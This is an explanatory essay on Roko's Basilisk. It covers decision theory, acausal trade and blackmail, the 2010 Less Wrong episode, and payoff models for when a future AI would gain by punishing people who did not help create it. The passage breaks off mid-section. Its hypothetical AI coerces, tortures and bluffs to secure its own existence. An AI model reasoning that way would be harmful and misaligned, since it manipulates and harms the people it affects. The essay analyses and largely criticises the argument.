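# Roko's Basilisk and acausal trade: does the threat need acausal reasoning, and what if the AI's goal is to punish?

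## The decision theory behind the argument

Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on Less Wrong, a community blog with many posts about AI and rational choice. It is named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person at risk. By the time such an AI existed, punishment could not change whether people had helped create it. The argument therefore works only if the AI would still have a reason to punish them, and if people living years earlier would have a reason to expect it to. Roko looked for both reasons in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and goals.

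Decision theorists usually evaluate acts by their expected utility. An agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent wants it, multiplies that number by a probability, and adds up the results for each act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. The probabilities therefore have to depend on the act, but decision theorists disagree about which kind of dependence should count.

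Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that ranks acts by what they would cause, holding fixed everything they cannot cause. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. P(K) is the same for every act, so the agent may not revise it by treating its own choice as evidence about how the world already is. This makes no difference for the student, because studying causes passing, but it makes a large difference once somebody has predicted the agent's choice.

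### Newcomb's problem

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which Less Wrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows the rules and the predictor's record.

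| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows CDT reasons that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change p, the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent takes both. The predictor is reliable, so she will usually have foreseen this choice and left the opaque box empty, and the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

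Now suppose the probability that the opaque box is full varies with the choice. Someone who takes only that box finds it full 99% of the time and averages $990,000. Someone who takes both boxes finds it full 1% of the time and averages $11,000. With these sums, taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, with a second player in place of the predictor. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without any contact. In an article about Roko's Basilisk on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, and both know it.

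| The agent's payoff | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $10 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $15 | $1 |

Under CDT, the agent treats the copy's choice as something it cannot causally affect. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 10p dollars and defecting is worth 15p + (1 − p), or 14p + 1. Defecting is therefore worth 4p + 1 dollars more, which is positive for any p. The agent defects, the copy reasons the same way and defects too, and each gets $1.

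An agent can also reason that two exact copies will make the same choice, which rules out two of the four cells in the table. The remaining outcomes are $10 each or $1 each, so the agent cooperates. As in Newcomb's problem, the match need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that cooperation still looks prudent against an opponent who matches one's choice only 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating would then average $9 and defecting $2.40.

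### The logical decision theories

Logical decision theory is a family of theories under which the agent one-boxes and cooperates with its copy. The agent takes into account everything that depends on its decision procedure, wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* states the theories' common principle: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."

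Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, yet anyone who sees the number on one can be fairly sure of the other, because both compute the same sum. A good predictor is related to the person she predicts in the same way. She has a model of that person's reasoning, and if the reasoning came out differently, so would the model. They call this subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from mere correlation. In one of their cases, a lesion gives people both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get the cancer more often, but the lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning, and giving up cigarettes would protect no one. A believer in logical decision theory therefore smokes in that case and still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Under evidential decision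 theory, an older rival of CDT, an agent picks the act that would be the best news about the world. This also leads to one-boxing, but in its standard form the theory leads to giving up cigarettes too.

Three members of the family come up in the debate over the Basilisk:

- Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's, and his main write-up dates from 2010. It keeps the causal diagrams of CDT and adds a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. That node influences both the agent's act and any accurate prediction of it, so in choosing the output the agent in effect settles both.
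- Updateless decision theory comes from the cryptographer Wei Dai, who had built on Yudkowsky's idea by 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, meaning a plan that fixes what it will do for each thing it may observe, and it picks the policy that looks best from before the observations came in. It then keeps to the plan even where the observation has made the planned act a pure cost.
- Functional decision theory is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017. They describe a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the agent asks which output of that function would have the best results. Their contribution was a single rule, set out for academic philosophers and compared case by case with CDT and evidential decision theory.

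In Parfit's hitchhiker, another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. She reads people well, and she will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying, so a traveller who follows CDT would not pay. The driver sees this and leaves him in the desert. A traveller whose policy is to pay loses $1,000 but is rescued. The payment comes after the rescue and cannot cause it, just as an AI that punishes people for a choice they made long before cannot affect that choice by punishing them.

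In this report, acausal reasoning means making a choice by considering how two decisions are linked even though neither causes the link. Acausal trade occurs when two agents that cannot communicate or affect each other each predict what the other will do and cooperate on that basis. The simplest example is cooperation between copies of the same agent. In principle, the agents can be any distance apart in space or time, but they need to know a great deal about each other. The hostile counterpart is acausal blackmail, a threat that is never communicated and is meant to work only because the target predicts it.

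Academic decision theorists remain divided, and CDT has strong support among them. Soares and Fallenstein, who reject it, still call it the academic standard. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. A forum post titled *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports a much wider gap among the decision theorists who answered, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one, though there were only 48 of them. The question was also only about boxes, so some of the one-boxers may well be evidential decision theorists who don't accept Yudkowsky's approach.

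The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that a rational person in front of the boxes still does better by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards the predicted act regardless of how the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. There is no neutral test to settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to judge an act by what it adds at the moment of choice or by how people who choose that way tend to fare. The logical theories are also incomplete, because they require an agent to work out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not actually give. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2014 that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

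### Precommitment and the credibility of threats

Both camps can favor committing to one box before the predictor makes her prediction. A follower of CDT would accept a chance to bind herself at that point, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box. This is precommitment, which means binding oneself to an act before the moment when one would prefer not to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can consistently hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and irrational to one-box when the time comes.

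So under CDT, timing matters a great deal. In Soares and Fallenstein's example of the copied agent, a programmer who can alter one agent's code after the copying should make it defect, since the change will not affect the other copy, whereas a programmer who writes the code before the copying should make it cooperate. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, followers of functional decision theory do not need a binding device, because they can simply act as they would have wished to bind themselves to act.

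Economists had met the same difficulty in studying threats. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) considered threats that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out. Suppose the threatener gains 100 if the target complies and loses 5 if he inflicts the punishment. Once the target refuses, punishing him won't recover the 100 and would lose the threatener another 5, so he doesn't punish. A target who can work this out ignores the threat.

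Schelling's solution was for the threatener to change his own incentives in advance, where the target can see it. Suppose he arranges to forfeit 20 whenever he fails to punish a refusal. After a refusal, he would then rather punish and lose 5 than hold back and lose 20. The target now has reason to believe the threat and gives in, so the threatener gets his 100 without punishing anybody. Schelling's example is two drivers who both want the right of way. Either can threaten to hit the other's car, but the threat is hard to believe because a collision would hurt both. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other realises it, the other has to yield.

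A threatener can also commit himself in less drastic ways. He can stake his reputation, so that carrying out one threat makes later ones more believable, or he can delegate the threat to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. Reputation gives even a follower of CDT a reason to punish, as long as he has later threats to make. These commitments must be in place before the target decides, and Schelling insisted that the target must also learn of them. In acausal blackmail, the target has to predict the commitment instead of being told about it.

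A logical decision theorist would treat the invented case as a choice between policies. If the target predicts the threatener accurately and would give in to a real threat, the policy of punishing refusals is worth 100 and the policy of never punishing is worth nothing. A threatener who chooses by policy may then really be willing to punish, even without a forfeit or a contract. If the target would refuse regardless, the same policy only loses 5. The case for follow-through (carrying out the punishment after the target's choice can no longer change) therefore depends on how the target responds to the prediction.

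### Means and ends

So far the threatener has wanted compliance and has valued punishment only as a means to it, so he would not punish if punishing achieved nothing. An agent values something as an end if it would still want that thing when nothing further came of it. In expected utility terms, the utility function assigns value directly to an end, while a means gets value only from the outcomes it makes more likely.

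Schelling saw that this matters for threats. A threatener might pretend to want revenge so badly that he would punish even at a loss to himself, but Schelling thought this option was "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful." If the threatener in the example values punishing a refuser at 8 for its own sake, then by punishing after a refusal he gains 8, loses 5 and comes out 3 ahead. He would therefore follow through under CDT, without any precommitment. The chapters that follow use the same distinction to separate two sorts of AI. An optimising AI values punishment only as a means to some other goal. A punishing AI has a goal that itself includes punishing non-contributors, the people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. However, valuing punishment as an end does not guarantee that the threatener will punish. If he valued it at 2, he would lose 3 by punishing, and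 with no other reason to do so he would let the refuser go.

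## Roko's argument of July 2010 and the first replies

Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010 under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It describes an optimising AI, which wants what is good for humanity and would punish people only because expecting punishment makes them do more to create the AI. Roko was writing for people who already gave money to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival. Some of them supported the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 22 July, Roko had posted about how such donors could give as much as possible without feeling guilty for neglecting their partners and families.

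Roko's original post is no longer on Less Wrong. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* (2021), a detailed account by editors hostile to the site, relies on a cached copy of the post and screenshots of some comments. The Alignment Forum article on the Basilisk and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quote the central passage in almost the same words as RationalWiki. All three may have taken it from the same copy, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the copy is accurate.

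### The premises

Roko starts from a "positive singularity", meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence that turns out well for humanity. He expects it to produce a singleton, which LessWrong contributors define as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top effectively controls its domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a message that McCluskey (1998) quotes, allowed that a singleton might contain many independent minds, but Roko meant one superintelligent AI.

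He also assumes that this AI's goal would be humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought things through, and then acts on it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could pursue human goals and still leave room for moral progress. He called the proposal obsolete as early as 2004, but people were still discussing it as a plan in 2010.

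With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the singularity goes well, the result will be a singleton that carries out humanity's CEV.
2. This AI would want to exist sooner and with greater certainty, because people suffer and die while they wait for it and because a catastrophe might prevent it from ever existing.
3. People who know about existential risks can help by giving money, and they would give more if they expected punishment for holding back.
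4. The AI would be an acausal decision-maker. It may therefore have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about the risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income, even though the punishment comes too late to change what they gave.
5. The AI would reason as a utilitarian, adding up everyone's welfare, and would accept the suffering of a few donors as the price of a larger benefit to everyone else.
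6. The people most at risk are those who have thought about this possibility, because they are the ones the threat can influence.

Roko concluded that a singularity that goes well for most people may be a "living hell" for many of those who worked for it, and that nobody should therefore build an AI with this goal.

RationalWiki's editors, summarising the post, mention more than 150,000 deaths a day. At that rate, an AI that could prevent them would save about 4.5 million lives by arriving a month earlier. *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans*, a later Less Wrong post, adds that the AI would want to exist in more possible worlds as well as earlier. Roko thought the stakes outweighed very long odds. When a commenter objected that even one in a billion was too high a probability for such an AI, he replied that 10^50 lives were at stake. On that figure, a one-in-a-billion chance of lowering the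 risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10^39 lives, and the suffering of a few thousand donors barely changes the total. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian."

The threat falls on donors who had done something about existential risk but not enough, whom Roko guessed might be "the least generous half", even though people who had ignored the risk would enjoy the good future. A donor who noticed this could try to escape by giving more. Roko thought this would only make her a more likely target, presumably because giving more out of fear of punishment shows that the threat works on her.

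### Where the acausal reasoning comes in

Most of the premises can be understood without knowing logical decision theory. A donor who was certain that the AI would punish her could follow CDT and still give everything, because giving now would cause the AI to spare her later. Acausal reasoning enters on the AI's side, where it is supposed to explain why the AI would punish anyone after the donations had stopped mattering, and why it would single out the people who had foreseen it.

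The Alignment Forum article illustrates the step with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first, and Bob is a program that somebody will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice has read Bob's program, so she knows this before he exists, and if she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money. If Bob follows CDT, however, he would regard Alice's choice as past and spend no resources on punishing her. Alice would see this in the program and keep her money. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can treat Alice's accurate prediction as depending on his own decision procedure, much as the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker treats the driver's reading of him, and so he has a possible reason to follow through. But Alice is much better placed than any real donor, because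 she can read Bob's exact program.

Roko's word "precommitted" fits poorly here. Schelling's threateners bind themselves before the target decides, and they make sure the target knows. An AI cannot bind itself before it exists, and by then the donors have already made their choices. If the word applies at all, it must mean that the AI follows a decision rule that makes it act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act beforehand.

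Another, more practical problem is that many of the donors might be dead by then. Roko supposed that the AI might simulate them, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the copies for it, so that the thought of the copies' suffering would motivate the originals. This only works on people who care about such a copy roughly as much as they care about themselves. Many people on Less Wrong did think of a perfect copy as the same person. RationalWiki's editors point out that for anyone who does not, the threat is empty and the AI has no reason to carry it out. This objection is weaker for donors who are still alive when the AI appears, since it could punish them directly.

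The idea of an uncommunicated threat predates Roko's post. RationalWiki traces it to a March 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong, another Less Wrong contributor, who presented acausal blackmail as a consequence of timeless decision theory. According to the same account, people at SIAI were already discussing something like the Basilisk among themselves by July. Roko made the discussion public and used it to argue against CEV.

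### The lottery ticket and Roko's own conclusion

Roko proposed the "quantum billionaire trick" as a way out for donors who could not give everything. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a random event happens in some branch of reality. A donor buys a lottery ticket and firmly commits to giving all the winnings to AI research. Since some version of her wins in some branch, Roko thought this would count as keeping her side of the bargain.

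In nearly all branches the donor gives no more than before, so the trick assumes that the AI would judge her by her policy across all of them. A commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, and he answered "sure".

Roko suggested the ticket to individuals, and he advised the people designing the AI to drop CEV and give it a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", where x-risk means existential risk. He argued by reduction to absurdity that CEV cannot be a good statement of what humanity values, because an AI pursuing it would torture some of its own supporters. His change would still let the AI offer rewards.

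This argument is vulnerable because it treats CEV as a form of utilitarianism. An AI that adds up welfare may torture a few people for the sake of many, but an AI that acts on what people would want on reflection will do so only if they would want it to. Yudkowsky later denied that an AI that tortured people this way could be called "friendly", on the grounds that torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values. If he is right, an AI that punished donors would not be carrying out CEV, and the absurd result would not count against CEV. Roko would then need a separate reason to think that people, on reflection, would favour the utilitarian answer to this question.

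### The first replies

Commenters on Less Wrong mostly rejected the argument. Their main objection was that an AI which already existed would gain nothing by punishing anyone for past decisions. The revision history of Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* shows that editors found this objection hard to state fairly. Until 2022 the article said that the AI could no longer affect the probability of its own existence, so torture would waste resources. An editor then changed this to say that the AI would "by default" see torture as a waste, since it "doesn't causally further its plans". The earlier wording assumed that only causal effects count, which Roko's acausal premise denies. The later wording leaves open whether some agents might have another kind of reason to torture, but the objection is then that Roko must supply one.

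Another commenter, Gerard, challenged the assumption that the threat would raise money. He thought that people who believed it would sooner storm SIAI with pitchforks than donate. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks", which is consistent with his wish to see CEV replaced. But this concession weakens his argument. If the threat mainly turns people against the project, it makes the AI less likely to exist, and an optimising AI would then have no reason to adopt a policy of punishing.

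RationalWiki also reports that some commenters were upset because they thought merely reading the post had made them more likely targets. Roko himself had mentioned one person at SIAI who had worried about the idea to the point of nightmares. The same RationalWiki article says the comments also contained "extensive refutation" of the idea.

Yudkowsky's reply became much better known than the others. Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a study of the episode as a form of implicit religion, dates the reply to 24 July 2010. In it, Yudkowsky held that a superintelligence has a motive to carry out acausal blackmail only if its target thinks about it in sufficient detail, so people should avoid thinking about distant blackmailers in that much detail. He also called Roko an idiot and wrote partly in capitals, and many later readers mistook his anger for a sign that he accepted Roko's argument.

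He gave no numbers, but the earlier example of a threatener who gains 100 from compliance and loses 5 by punishing helps to show why detail matters. Let c be the probability that a donor complies if the AI really has a policy of punishing, and let c₀ be the probability that she complies if it has no such policy. Compared with never punishing, the policy is worth

100(c − c₀) − 5(1 − c)

Suppose the donor has only a vague and frightening picture of the AI. She would have the same picture whatever the AI was going to do, so c equals c₀ and the first term is zero. If both are 0.3, the policy loses 3.5. Some donors comply out of fear, but they would have complied anyway, so the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Now suppose the donor can predict the AI perfectly and gives in only to a real threat. Then c is 1, c₀ is 0, and the policy is worth 100, so her detailed and accurate thinking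 gives the AI its motive to punish.

Detailed thought is not enough, because a donor who predicted the AI perfectly and refused anyway would also leave c equal to c₀. Yudkowsky also recognised this, and recommended accepting beneficial acausal trades while ignoring blackmail. He wanted to leave any worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly AI, which he thought would probably also cancel out the effects of real blackmailers. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew the necessary detail, and he was not sure that he knew it himself. He still treated the idea as dangerous. He thought Roko had done something that might give superintelligences a stronger motive to blackmail people, and that everyone should be extremely careful not to do that.

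### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky deleted the post and its discussion, within four hours according to RationalWiki. In a notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, which it "hopefully" was. He then banned the subject from Less Wrong, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

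Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never believed an AI pursuing CEV would torture people, and that he had treated that part of the post as a red herring. He was worried about the whole class of similar arguments. If somebody could repair one of them, it might harm the people who understood it, and he saw no benefit to readers that would justify the risk. He called such ideas information hazards, meaning information that can harm people who learn it. He also admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish, because he had never made clear that he thought Roko was wrong.

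Yudkowsky gave this explanation years later, but it fits the record from 2010 reasonably well. In his original comment he was already concerned with what superintelligences in general might have a motive to do, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk. He wrote "hopefully" in his notice, so he was less than certain at the time, though he may have been unsure about variants rather than Roko's own version. Neither text supports the common belief that he banned the argument because he thought it was sound.

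The ban made the argument harder to assess. According to RationalWiki, moderators removed discussions made up mostly of counterarguments, and worried Less Wrong readers began writing to RationalWiki's editors for help.

### How the argument was turned around

For several years RationalWiki was the main source of information about the Basilisk. Its editors compared the argument to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's case for living as a believer in God because the possible reward and punishment are so large. On this reading, the Basilisk is a reason to support the AI's development, financially or otherwise, to escape punishment. The comparison spread to other sites. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) calls the idea "a sort of a transhumanist Pascal's Wager" and recommends RationalWiki as the definitive source. But the 2021 version of RationalWiki's article also notes that Roko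 wanted to expose a possible flaw in CEV, and quotes his proposal to replace it.

Rob Bensinger, a Less Wrong contributor, published a correction in October 2015, when the ban ended. He pointed out that Roko had argued for the opposite of what these accounts suggested. Both versions claim that if people build this AI, it will punish those who did not help. The popular version adds that the AI is coming, so people should help to build it, whereas Roko added that the punishment would be intolerable, so people should not build it. Bensinger also noted that none of the accounts gave an example of anyone using the argument to raise money. He thought this mattered because using a bad argument to extort donations is a much more serious charge than running a website where someone once posted one.

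The two versions also depend on different assumptions about the future. As a reason to donate, the argument requires the AI to be more or less inevitable, because otherwise people could protect themselves by not building it. RationalWiki's summary describes the superintelligence as "hypothetical, but inevitable". Roko's version did not need this assumption. He thought the people working on AI could still choose another goal for it, and he was trying to persuade them to do so.

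In a July 2014 article in Slate, David Auerbach wrote that the Basilisk endangers only people who have committed themselves to timeless decision theory, since an AI that saw blackmail working on them would have a reason to use it. This is closer to Yudkowsky's reasoning than the comparison with Pascal is, though it assumes that a follower of the theory would give in. Auerbach also wrote that at least some Less Wrong members believed all the premises. The Alignment Forum article objects that he and other writers had no evidence for this apart from the moderators' own actions.

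In a 2016 survey, 1,606 people connected with Less Wrong answered whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the Basilisk. Of these, 1,275 (79.4%) said no, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 142 (8.8%) simply said yes. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not represent the wider community. A person can also feel anxious about an argument without believing it.

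## What a deal with a future AI would require, 2010 to 2014

In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky wanted people to leave any worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly AI, but he did not explain what such a trade involves. Joshua Fox (2012) did so in *Acausal trade*, a LessWrong wiki article that others have since edited. It describes a deal between two agents who may have no direct evidence of each other. Each infers that the other may exist, predicts what it wants and how it will behave, and then does what the other wants, expecting the same in return. Neither can rely on a court or on the other's reputation.

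### How the trade works

Fox traces the idea to Douglas Hofstadter, who used the word "superrationality" for cooperation between people who expect each other to reason alike. In one of Hofstadter's games, twenty strangers each decide whether to ask for a billion dollars, and a player gets the money only if nobody else asks. If all twenty reason alike and settle on the same firm choice, whether to ask or not, nobody gets anything. Their best shared plan is for each player to ask with a probability of one in twenty. Exactly one player then asks about 38% of the time, so each player wins about $19 million on average.

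Hofstadter's players resemble one another, but the two parties to an acausal trade may have different minds and goals. In Fox's example, one agent has most use for time and the other for space. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first is in a world with plenty of space, where it can produce 1 unit of value for itself or 10 for the other agent. The second is in a world with plenty of time and has the same choice. Each gets 1 if both work for themselves and 10 if both work for each other. But an agent that works for itself while the other keeps to the deal gets 11, so the trade is a prisoner's dilemma.

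An agent doesn't need to be sure that its partner exists. It can estimate the probability and adjust its effort accordingly, or divide its effort among several possible partners. It does need a way to predict what a partner would do, and the current edition of LessWrong's article *Acausal Trade* lists four. The agent might know the partner's source code, know that the partner's mind works much like its own, or predict the partner's behaviour by simulation or analysis. The fourth method requires the least knowledge. The agent knows only that the partner is probably a powerful optimiser (an agent that is very good at getting what it wants), with a certain goal and a use for resources, and asks what the best possible program for that goal would do. A person thinking about a future superintelligence would have to rely on something like this, because she has no code to read and her mind is probably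 very different from the superintelligence's.

An agent might also consider cheating by letting its partner cooperate and then backing out. Fox replies that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this and not cooperated. This reply depends on how good the prediction is, because an agent loses nothing by cheating if its partner cannot tell it from an honest trader.

Fox adds that the weaker party must have something worthwhile to give the stronger one. Roko's donors meet this condition, though they are far weaker than the AI, because only people who live before it can help create it. The AI comes later, so it could learn what they did from records, without any exotic reasoning. Only the donor must rely on prediction, because nothing the AI does can cause her to expect punishment.

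### Alice and Bob

The Alignment Forum article began as a wiki page, which Bensinger announced in his 2015 correction, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. In the article's case of Alice and Bob, Alice is the earlier party and can predict Bob perfectly. As before, she has read his program and is certain that somebody will run it. Suppose the money she might leave him is worth 100 to Bob, and that rewarding or punishing her would make him worse off by 1.

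If Bob follows CDT, he would not pay 1 to punish Alice for a choice she has already made, or to reward her once he has the money. Alice can see this in the code, so she expects neither punishment nor reward and keeps her money. Bob therefore cannot use acausal blackmail or make an acausal trade.

If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can treat her prediction as depending on his program. If she pays because the program punishes people who keep their money, the policy is worth 100 to Bob and costs him nothing, because he never has to punish her.

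Bob also has to know something about Alice. In the Alignment Forum's version, they have common knowledge of each other's source code, meaning that each knows the other's code, knows that the other knows, and so on. If Alice would keep the money whatever Bob did, he would gain nothing from a policy of punishing her. The case therefore supports only the claim that a later agent can have a reason to threaten an earlier one if each understands the other perfectly and the earlier one would give in. It doesn't establish how much less knowledge would be enough.

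### Offers and threats

Bob's program combines an offer with a threat, since he does things Alice likes if she pays and things she dislikes if she refuses. Turning down an offer leaves her no worse off than if Bob had left her alone, but defying a threat leaves her worse off if he carries it out. Suppose the payment costs her 10, the reward is worth 15 to her, and the punishment would leave her 50 worse off.

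| Alice's result | Alice pays | Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob makes only the offer | +5 | 0 |
| Bob makes only the threat | −10 | −50 |
| Bob leaves her alone | (no payment) | 0 |

With the offer, she pays and ends up 5 ahead, and Bob gains too. With the threat, she may also decide to pay, since losing 10 is better than losing 50, but she would have preferred that Bob had never taken an interest in her. Yudkowsky could therefore consistently recommend accepting acausal trades and ignoring acausal blackmail, even though both rely on the same kind of prediction.

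Roko's argument describes a threat. An optimising AI that did not expect to influence donors would have no reason to harm them, and they would enjoy the good future with everyone else. A donor who must choose between giving up all her disposable income and suffering punishment is worse off either way, unless her money does enough for that future to make up for the loss.

A commenter on Bensinger's post suggested, apparently as a joke, that anyone who gave in to the Basilisk had made a bad trade, and should have demanded a vast reward for a half-hearted effort and promised to build an AI that makes paperclips if they didn't get it. This counteroffer is also partly a threat, and it relies on the donor's bargaining power. If the AI needs her help to exist, she has some reason to ask why the AI should set the terms.

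### When a policy of punishing pays

The earlier comparison between punishing and never punishing can be turned into a general condition. Let b be the AI's gain from one person's contribution and c its loss from punishing one non-contributor. Let q be the chance that a person contributes if the AI has a policy of punishing, and q − D the chance if it has no such policy, so that D is the part of q that depends on the AI really having the policy.

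Per person, never punishing is worth (q − D) × b, and the policy of punishing is worth q × b − (1 − q) × c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that the policy pays if

D × b > (1 − q) × c

Suppose b is 100, c is 1, and 10% of people would contribute to an AI that never punished anyone. Then q is 0.1 + D, and the condition becomes 100D > 0.9 − D, so D must be more than about 0.0089, or 0.9 percentage points. The figures for a thousand people who foresee the AI are as follows.

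| D, in percentage points | Contributors | Gain from extra contributions | Cost of punishing the rest | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | −900 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 500 | 895 | −395 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 900 | 891 | +9 |
| 2 | 120 | 2,000 | 880 | +1,120 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 90,000 | 0 | +90,000 |

In the bottom row, everybody gives in and the AI never has to punish anyone, as with Alice and Bob. In the row for 0.9, the gain from nine extra contributors offsets the cost of punishing 891 people. The threshold for D depends heavily on the cost per person punished. It would be 0.009 percentage points at a cost of 0.01, and 45 percentage points at a cost of 100. For an AI that cares about people, c would also have to include the suffering it inflicts. The calculation also assumes that the AI can judge its policy as though the donors had not yet chosen, which is disputed.

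The calculation is different for offers, because the AI has to use resources when an offer succeeds, whereas it uses them on a threat only when the threat fails. If rewarding a contributor also takes 1 unit, rewarding benefits the AI overall once D × b is greater than q × c, which here requires a D of only about 0.1 percentage points. Because there are so few contributors, the AI has few people to reward and a great many to punish. An optimising AI would therefore do better with offers, unless threats changed people's behaviour much more effectively or took far fewer resources to carry out.

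Some people would contribute out of fear regardless of what the AI really meant to do. They belong in the 10% base rate and add nothing to D. If people cannot tell a real policy from a bluff, D is zero, and the AI that punishes takes the loss of 900 shown in the top row.

### Yudkowsky's objection of 2014

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a 2014 Reddit thread, which the Alignment Forum article quotes at length. He conceded that the commenters' main objection from 2010 relies on causal decision theory, and that it is doubtful under most theories that allow cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, including his own. He therefore needed a different objection that would apply to an AI following a logical decision theory.

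This second objection is a version of the problem of cheating. An AI that wants contributions does best if people believe its threat and it doesn't carry it out. Yudkowsky compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by convincing the other that cooperation will be returned, and then defecting. In the example above, suppose 109 people contribute because they expect the AI to punish. Punishing the other 891 would leave it with 10,900 − 891 = 10,009, while bluffing would leave it with the full 10,900.

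In this example, the AI has a reason to follow through on its threat only if donors could tell punishing from bluffing and would have given less to a bluffer. A bluffing AI would then have just 100 contributors and a total of 10,000, which is 9 less than it gets by punishing.

Yudkowsky thought this would take very strong knowledge of the AI. Two AIs that knew each other well enough and badly wanted to cooperate might manage it, but as far as he could tell, there was "literally nobody on Earth, including me" who knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they were deliberately trying. People also have no reason to try. Trading partners both benefit from being predictable, so both will work at it, but someone who learns to tell a blackmailer's real threats from its bluffs only gives the blackmailer a reason to stop bluffing.

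The claim about bluffing follows from the payoffs and is hard to dispute if the AI values punishment only as a means. The claim about knowledge is a judgement of what people could know in 2014, and Yudkowsky offered no proof of it. He also mentioned other obstacles, which readers cannot assess because he refused to describe them in case somebody found a way around the ones he had given.

His argument also protects people only while they remain ignorant. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for anxious newcomers to Less Wrong, calls it "still a fairly good explanation" of why such threats don't work on humans. A commenter agrees about humans but worries about future advanced AIs, which might be able to inspect or model each other closely enough to tell a real threat from a bluff.

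### Could a rough guess be enough?

Yudkowsky requires very strong knowledge, but in the example the policy becomes worthwhile as soon as D exceeds 0.9 percentage points. Another commenter on Raemon's post makes much the same point, asking why the AI wouldn't consider torturing people worthwhile if it would slightly raise the probability that they cooperate.

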